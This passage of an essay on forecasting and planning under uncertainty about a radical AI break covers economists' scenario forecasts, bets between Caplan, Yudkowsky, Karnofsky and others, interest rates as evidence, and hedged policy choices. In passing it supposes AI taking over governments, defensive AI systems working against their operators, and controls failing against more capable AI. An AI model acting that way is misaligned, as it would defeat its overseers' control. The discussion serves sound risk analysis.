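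The main drawback is indecision. Suppose someone offers her a bet that wins $15 if there is a break and loses $10 if there isn't, and then a second bet with the payoffs reversed. Each bet looks bad on some of her probabilities, so she may turn down both, even though taking both would win her $5 for certain. The philosopher Adam Elga used an example like this in 2010 to argue that rational people need precise probabilities. Defenders of imprecision can reply that she should consider the two bets together, but then they need a rule for connecting her choices over time.

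An easier option is for the forecaster to keep a single probability for making decisions and report how much it depends on the weights she gives the scenarios. If she gives a break 40%, she can also report what her forecasts would be at 20% and 60%. Readers then learn how unsure she is about the weights, and she can still choose between bets.

### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about its effects

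In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, researchers asked economists to split their beliefs explicitly among three scenarios for what AI could do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks. The economists gave each scenario a probability, then forecast growth under each one and overall.

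| Economists' forecasts | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | |
| Median yearly growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |

Weighting the three growth forecasts by their probabilities gives 2.47%, almost exactly the overall figure. Medians don't have to average out like this, but the close match suggests that the economists as a group were consistent when they forecast both big advances in AI and ordinary growth. They don't expect even rapid progress in AI to change growth much.

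Individual economists were less consistent. To analyze disagreement, the researchers fitted a curve to each economist's forecasts. Depending on the question, they dropped between 11% and 21% of these curves because the overall forecast was too narrow to match the probability the economist gave the rapid scenario. For example, someone who gives the rapid scenario a 30% chance, with a median forecast of 8% growth in it, can't also be 90% sure that growth will stay below 4%. Some of these inconsistencies may have come from the curve-fitting rather than from the economists' beliefs.

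The economists expected growth of 3.5% a year in the late 2040s if AI progress is rapid, while the AI experts expected 5.3%. No group's median came near the 30% growth that some writers on AI have discussed. In the rapid scenario, the economists also expected 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, down from about 62% now. The researchers attribute roughly half of that fall to AI. But the economists were very uncertain, and the median economist's 10th and 90th percentiles for growth in the late 2040s were 1% and 7%.

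The researchers then divided the total spread in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 into four parts.

| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

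So the economists disagreed almost entirely about what AI would do to the economy. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025, that people mainly disagree about how fast AI will improve.

The 0.3% is so low partly because the economists expect similar growth in every scenario. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But they expect growth in that scenario to be only about one percentage point higher than in the other two taken together, so a 13-point difference in probability changes the growth forecast by only 0.13 points. If they expected 20% growth from rapid progress, the same difference would change the forecast by more than two points. Cunningham could therefore still be right about people who expect AI to transform the economy.

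The method may also misclassify some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. Two economists can both choose "rapid" while one imagines AI that only just qualifies and the other imagines something far more capable, and their growth forecasts may differ as a result. The researchers think this effect was small, because most people who departed from the descriptions did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robots. They also suggest that the historical growth figures shown in the survey may have pulled everyone's forecasts towards past growth rates.

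A forecaster who separates the two questions can work out how to respond to news about AI. Suppose one person thinks rapid progress has a 50% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 20% chance of causing an economic boom. Another person puts those chances at 20% and 50%. If both rule out a boom without rapid progress, both put the overall chance of a boom at 10%. But if AI does progress rapidly, the first should move to 20% and the second to 50%.

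## Bets and plans that cover both scenarios

A forecaster can coherently give 60% to the trend continuing and 40% to a break, but she must choose one set of bets, savings and plans. Economists often infer people's beliefs from such choices. This method works badly for beliefs about a radical break, because the break could change what her winnings are worth.

### What a bet reveals

Suppose a ticket pays a dollar if a break happens by 2030. A forecaster who gives the break a 40% chance would normally pay up to 40 cents for it, but only if a dollar is as useful to her after a break as it would be without one. Let *v* be the value of a dollar after a break, as a multiple of its value without one. Her highest price then follows from:

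*price ÷ (1 − price) = odds of a break × v*

Suppose a bettor gives a radical break a 40% chance but expects a dollar to be worth a tenth as much to her afterward. The odds at which she should bet then fall from 2:3 to 1:15, so she should pay only about 6 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the break happens. Someone who gives the break a 6% chance and expects money to keep its value would pay the same, so we can't tell from the price alone which of them is buying. If she expects money to be worthless after a break, she should pay nothing, however sure she is that the break will happen.

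Money could become worthless to her because she is dead, or nearly worthless because everyone is rich. It could also become more valuable. If she thinks she would lose her job in a break while the shops stay open, a dollar might be worth three times as much to her, and she should pay 67 cents.

### Paying the pessimist first

The optimist can get around the problem by paying in advance. In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI that doesn't share human goals hasn't ended the world before 2030. Under the terms that Caplan (2017) published, the world has not ended if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, so Caplan would win even if AI had taken over every government by then.

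Doubling the money might suggest that Yudkowsky gave the world a 50% chance of ending, but Caplan could have earned interest on his $100 in the meantime. If *r* is the yearly interest rate after inflation and *T* is the number of years, the bet is fair when:

*chance that the world ends = 1 − (1 + r)^T ÷ 2*

Yudkowsky gains on average if the true chance is higher than this, and Caplan gains if it is lower. The table also includes Caplan's newer bet with Greg Colbourn, who expects AI to cause a catastrophe soon (Caplan 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). Caplan paid $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to 2030. The table rounds the length of this bet up to four years.

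| Interest rate after inflation | Break-even chance, 2017 bet (13 years) | Break-even chance, 2026 bet (4 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5.5% | 0% | 38% |
| 10% | none: the bet is a cheap loan | 27% |

Caplan regards the 2017 bet mainly as a wager that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years. If borrowing the money elsewhere would have cost Yudkowsky 6% after inflation, he should have accepted the bet even if he was certain that the world would survive. The economist Scott Sumner asked in a comment how the bet differed from any other loan. One of the parties might also forget to settle the bet or be unable to.

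Yudkowsky said the bet didn't necessarily reflect a strong belief. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one against AlphaGo and one against Donald Trump, while Caplan kept winning his. Yudkowsky joked that he was using Caplan's luck to save the world. The 2026 bet is better evidence of what the pessimist believes, because repaying double after four years amounts to about 19% annual interest after inflation. Someone who could borrow at 10% would expect to lose money unless he thought the chance of extinction was above 27%. This assumes he is betting to make money rather than to draw attention to the danger.

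Caplan says he has never met anyone worried about AI doom who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, and he thinks they would if they took their view seriously. Kokotajlo had already answered part of this in *How can I bet on short timelines?*. He gave about a 50% chance that by 2030 the world would pass a point of no return, after which money would be useless to him. He agreed that a cheap loan was better than any bet, even one paid in advance. But he didn't need more money for his research, and small sums wouldn't buy the knowledge and help he needed. A reader added that banks rarely lend much more than the value of the borrower's collateral.

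Kokotajlo suggested trading effort instead of betting money. People who expected AI to take longer would work as if his forecast were right for five years, and then he would work as if theirs were. He would get their help while it was still useful, whereas a cash prize would come too late.

### A bet on feast or famine

Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, made a bet with Caplan that covers both good and bad breaks. According to Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise, Caplan wins $1,000. Both sums rise with inflation. Output would have to grow by about 7% a year to quadruple in 20 years, and Karnofsky believes his side of the bet would have lost over every earlier 20-year period in history.

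Karnofsky breaks even at a one-in-six (17%) chance of winning if a dollar is worth the same to him in every outcome. But suppose his income moves with the world economy and a dollar's value to him is inversely proportional to his income. If he expects only the boom, the $5,000 is worth a quarter as much to him, and he needs a 44% chance of winning. If he expects only the collapse, it is worth twice as much, and he needs only 9%. The same bet can therefore fit very different beliefs about how likely a break is, depending on which kind of break he expects.

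Caplan will decide who has won, and he has promised to count production that official statistics would miss, such as factories that AI systems build in space for their own purposes. So the bet also depends on Karnofsky's trust in him.

### The search for bets in 2021

Another solution is to bet on events that would come before a break, while money is still useful. This works only if the two sides disagree about those events. In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find such disagreements and mostly failed. Christiano expected smooth growth that would eventually become extremely fast, and Yudkowsky expected fairly ordinary years and then a sudden end, so both would forecast the next few years largely by extending existing trends.

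Christiano offered to bet on almost anything, including scores on AI tests, machine translation and industrial robots. Yudkowsky couldn't name an event on which he was sure their predictions differed. He thought the future was mostly unpredictable, and he complained that whenever he suggested a test, he was told that Christiano's view described conditions too different from today's. Christiano did expect smooth progress mainly in crowded fields where a lot of money was at stake. He agreed that his view depended on advanced AI coming from such a field, while Yudkowsky thought it might come from a neglected one.

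Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from far less play than earlier programs. Yudkowsky first thought it might refute Christiano's view, because he believed the gain was tenfold or more. An outside estimate then put it at about fourfold. Christiano replied that progress on the same problem had been roughly fourfold and twofold in the two preceding years. Google DeepMind also published similar work almost immediately, so the small team wasn't far ahead of the big laboratories, and Yudkowsky conceded the point.

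He added that even in a world of sudden jumps, the person who expects smooth progress will look right in most weeks. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance each week to a surprising jump and another gives 3%. Each quiet week favors the first by 99 to 97, so after 51 quiet weeks she is ahead by 2.8 to 1. A single jump in the last week of the year favors the second by 3 to 1, which brings them almost level. Judging them after a few quiet months would therefore unfairly favor the first forecaster, just as judging them right after a jump would unfairly favor the second.

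Yudkowsky had also listed things that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as world output doubling over a four-year period before the world ends. Christiano was happy to bet on fast growth, but he saw that Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet until the end of the world was near. Christiano proposed to concede if, for example, the economy grew by 50% in a year after growing by less than 10% the year before. He admitted that paying out so late was unsatisfying.

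They did find one clean disagreement. Christiano, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, recorded it in early 2022. He gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in one of the years from 2022 to 2025, close to what experts said in the tournament that summer. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, and Christiano treated this as exactly 16%. No money changed hands. They staked credibility, measured in bits, where one bit is a likelihood ratio of 2:

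*if an AI wins gold: 16% ÷ 8% = 2, or 1 bit for Yudkowsky*

*if none does: 92% ÷ 84% = 1.1, or about 1/8 of a bit for Christiano*

Christiano also wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he warned that the result would provide little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had been working on AI that proves theorems.

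In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold level. According to the company's account, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the model sat two four-and-a-half-hour sessions without tools or internet access. Christiano confirmed that the answer was yes. A reader who had trusted the two men equally could now trust Yudkowsky up to twice as much on such questions. Christiano had suggested early on that readers should make this change, but he withdrew the suggestion because neither man had thought about the Olympiad for long. By the time the question was settled, one follower of the debate had lost track of which larger theories the two predictions came from.

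### What interest rates show

Markets combine the choices of millions of people, so they might reveal beliefs that private bets don't. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that interest rates can show whether people expect transformative AI, meaning AI that causes either explosive growth or human extinction. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so real interest rates have to rise until enough people are willing to lend. Rates also rise if people expect to die before they can spend their savings. Real rates over 30 to 50 years were low in January 2023, so Chow and colleagues conclude that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or investors were badly underestimating it.

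If a lender sees a 20% chance that extinction will make her money worthless before a ten-year loan comes due, she needs 1/0.8, or 1.25 times, the usual repayment. That adds about 2.3 percentage points a year to the interest rate. If she instead sees a 20% chance of being ten times richer by then, when an extra dollar would be worth a tenth as much to her, she needs 1/0.82, or about 1.22 times, the usual repayment, which adds about 2 points. These increases are so similar that a high rate wouldn't show whether people expected extinction or great wealth.

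A 20% chance of extinction over 30 years would add only 0.7 percentage points to annual interest rates, and many other things could cause a change that small. A 90% chance would add 8 points. The low rates of 2023 were therefore good evidence that savers weren't confident of transformative AI within 30 years, but poor evidence that they gave it less than a 20% chance.

The later paper version of the argument, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), proposes using market prices to forecast when transformative AI will arrive. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) argues that beliefs about AI should affect even US Treasury bonds, which have no direct connection to AI. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Maresca models households that compete for wealth before AI arrives, accepting lower returns from productive investments because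 wealth itself will give them an advantage later. In this model too, interest rates could rise well before any breakthrough.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms, so its effect on rates is less clear. For example, if growth brings new goods, such as expensive treatments that add decades of life, people might save more now to afford them. They might also save more if they expect AI to take their jobs. Someone who fears extinction may still plan for survival, since her plans matter only if she survives.

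Critics also doubt that well-informed traders can correct the rate. A trader who knows that transformative AI is coming gains nothing from a bet that pays out after it arrives. She can spend more of her own money, but moving world interest rates would take something like tens of millions of savers doing the same. She can profit if rates rise before AI arrives, but that is a bet on when other people will notice. If the critics are right, long-term rates reflect the beliefs of ordinary savers more than the forecasts of experts. Investors who expect rapid progress can bet on it more easily by buying shares in companies that make AI or its chips. These shares can pay out before transformative AI arrives, so their prices are more likely to reflect what informed traders think, although the prices depend on beliefs about who will profit as well as about AI's progress.

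### Choosing a plan for two scenarios

A planner has to work with her own probability of a break, whether or not anyone can infer it from her bets. Suppose a government is choosing a ten-year plan. A continuity plan spends all the money on helping schools and firms adopt AI. A break plan spends almost all of it on emergency preparations. A hedge funds most of the adoption work and the most urgent preparations. The payoffs below are invented, and *p* is the probability of a break.

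| Plan | Payoff without a break | Payoff with a break | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity plan | 10 | −50 | 10 − 60*p* |
| Break plan | 2 | 20 | 2 + 18*p* |
| Hedge | 8 | 10 | 8 + 2*p* |

The hedge beats the continuity plan when:

*8 + 2p > 10 − 60p, so p > 2/62, or about 3%*

It beats the break plan when:

*8 + 2p > 2 + 18p, so p < 6/16, or about 38%*

The government should therefore hedge if it puts the chance of a break anywhere between about 3% and 38%. At 20%, the expected payoffs are −2 for the continuity plan, 5.6 for the break plan and 8.4 for the hedge. A minister who puts the chance at 5% and an adviser who puts it at 35% should both choose the hedge, despite their very different forecasts.

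Whether to hedge depends on the payoffs as much as on the forecast. If the loss from a break under the continuity plan were 500 instead of 50, hedging would become worthwhile once the probability of a break reached 0.4%. People who agree that a break is unlikely can therefore disagree about precautions because they disagree about how bad it would be.

### When hedging fails

This hedge works because a little preparation removes most of the damage. Dividing the budget doesn't always do that. If each half of the budget bought exactly half of a plan's results, the government would get 6 without a break and −15 with one. Whatever the probability of a break, its expected payoff would be halfway between those of the continuity plan and the break plan, so one of those plans would do at least as well as the split.

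Half-measures can also be worse than the average. Half a flood wall costs a lot and stops no water. Similarly, a government that buys half the equipment needed to shut down a dangerous AI system might get a payoff of 3 without a break and −30 with one. The continuity and break plans are equally good when *p* is about 10%, with an expected payoff of 3.8 each. A compromise that does worse than the better plan in each scenario is worth choosing at some probability only if its expected payoff at that *p* is above 3.8. The hedge in the table has an expected payoff of 8.2 there, while the half-built shutdown system has one of −0.4.

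Some actions also undo each other. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that restricting powerful AI to a few organizations might help to contain a superintelligence, but would worsen the ordinary risks of AI by concentrating the market. Encouraging open-source AI, which anyone can copy and modify, would reduce those ordinary risks but might make a superintelligence harder to contain. A government that funds open models while restricting the chips needed to run them could pay for both policies without getting the benefits of either.

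### Planning without an agreed probability

Planners who can't agree on a probability can use robust decision making, a method that RAND Corporation researchers developed in the early 2000s. Analysts test each plan against many possible futures, rather than looking for the best plan for the most likely one, and identify the conditions under which it fails. They then change the plan to cover those failures and test it again. Decision-makers can see what each version gives up in the good cases to do better in the bad ones.

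The method still requires judgement about which failures matter, because two rules that use no probabilities lead to different plans in the example. One common rule is to choose the plan with the best worst case. That is the hedge, whose worst result is 8, compared with 2 for the break plan and −50 for the continuity plan. Another rule is to choose the plan with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how far a plan falls short of the best plan for the future that arrives. That is the break plan, whose largest regret is 8. The hedge's largest regret is 10, because the break plan would have scored 20 in a break.

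A plan can also be valuable because it leaves other plans available. Suppose the government starts with the hedge and can switch at no cost if it learns in time which future is coming. With a 20% chance of a break, it can then expect 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12, instead of 8.4 from keeping the hedge. If it has only a 50% chance of learning in time, it can expect 10.2. A law that expires unless parliament renews it makes switching easier than a permanent law does. But if the break comes as suddenly as Yudkowsky expects, the government may get no warning, and the ability to switch would then be worth nothing.

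The economist Matt Clancy built a model for Open Philanthropy to assess whether the benefits of faster science outweigh the danger that new knowledge will help people cause catastrophes. He allowed for a radical break by including a yearly chance that the world enters a new regime in which his model no longer applies. If that chance is 2% a year, for example, a benefit due in two years keeps 96% of its value and one due in 30 years keeps 55%. At 10% a year, the 30-year benefit keeps only 4%. An official can use this approach to compare research projects without describing the new regime.

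The approach assumes that today's science has no effect after the break. This convenient assumption may leave out the most important effects, since research today could change when a break comes or how well it goes.

### Resilience and speculative risk

Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can give a usable probability of an AI catastrophe, so they reject the usual way of accounting for small chances of disaster in policy, which is to multiply the harm by its probability and weigh the result against the costs. In passages the AI Futures Project quotes, they call for policymakers to focus on resilience, the ability to cope with developments nobody expected. Against AI-written scam emails, for example, they would improve email filters and browser warnings instead of trying to build a model that can't write a scam. They want governments to reject nonproliferation, meaning limits on who can have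 powerful AI, because they think it makes society less resilient.

Because they object mainly to restricting people's freedom on the strength of disputed estimates, they are more willing to compromise on research funding.

The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are selective in demanding well-founded probabilities, since they worry about AI's effect on social trust even though nobody has a precise model of it. The Project also doesn't accept that wider access to AI makes society easier to protect. It argues that a government trying to cut off a terrorist group's money quickly would find this easier with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies, and that defensive AI doesn't help if the defender's own AI systems are working against it.

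The project expects companies to reach dangerous abilities first, so it favors rules for them and treaties between countries, and it denies wanting to ban open-source AI while leaving companies alone. It thinks the rules and treaties would reduce both the concentration of power and the risk of losing control. The project would prepare now even if the danger were 50 or 100 years away, and it compares waiting to the decades in which doctors overused antibiotics and bacteria became resistant.

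The payoff example suggests that both sides can be right about different policies. A precaution that gives up little is worth taking at any probability above a few percent, so it doesn't require a precise estimate. The break plan gives up most of the benefits of ordinary progress and is the best choice only above 38%. A government that wants to impose such a plan needs a defensible probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest here. The difficult cases are restrictions that give up a moderate amount, where the size of the possible disaster matters as much as its probability.

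### The joint statement and the early deadline

In 2025, the two groups published a list of things they agreed on. Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, wrote the first draft after talking to both. According to Asterisk, they supported several of the same policies despite their different forecasts. Both wanted to keep current AI from controlling critical systems such as nuclear weapons and data centres. They wanted companies to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, whistleblowers to have stronger protection, and governments to hire people who understand the technology. Both also thought that spreading AI through the economy was generally good, partly because people would learn about its weaknesses by using it.

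Most of these measures are hedges in the sense of the payoff example, since they have little downside if AI stays ordinary and could help a great deal if it doesn't. The two groups disagreed about how far such measures would suffice. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to manage AI in large part through outside controls. *AI 2027* argued that these controls would fail against AI much more capable than people, so developers also had to make its goals safe.

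In 2025, everyone who signed expected the world to look basically the same in early 2029. They no longer share that forecast, because the AI Futures Project now thinks a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies slow down. But both groups listed audits and whistleblower protection because they considered them sensible on any timeline, so the change in dates is a reason to introduce these measures sooner rather than replace them.

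Mowshowitz sets a stricter test, under which a plan is bad if it assumes that superintelligence won't arrive in 2027, or if it assumes that the crucial events will happen that year and has no fallback if they come later. A company that will finish its safety research in 2032 fails this test because it might be too late, as does a campaigner who spends all her savings and goodwill by the end of 2027, since she might still be needed in 2032.

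Mowshowitz has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if it arrives in 2027. He concludes that the world needs more time, and Christiano now calls for a pause until safety and security are much better. A pause is closer to the plan for a break than to the hedge, because it would delay the benefits of AI even if no break was coming. The harm from a pause would depend on how long it lasted and whether governments could end it if the danger turned out to be small.

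People with less power than governments can partly cover both scenarios by doing things in the right order. Kokotajlo argued that people should give early scenarios more weight than their probability alone suggests, because people have more influence over those scenarios. Suppose a research group gives early arrival a 30% chance, and a month of work now would do three times as much good if AI arrives early as if it arrives late. The early case then contributes 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 to the value of that month, and the late case contributes 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The group should start with work that would help in 2027, such as testing the models that companies are about to release, and keep enough money and staff for slower research in case 2027 is an ordinary year.
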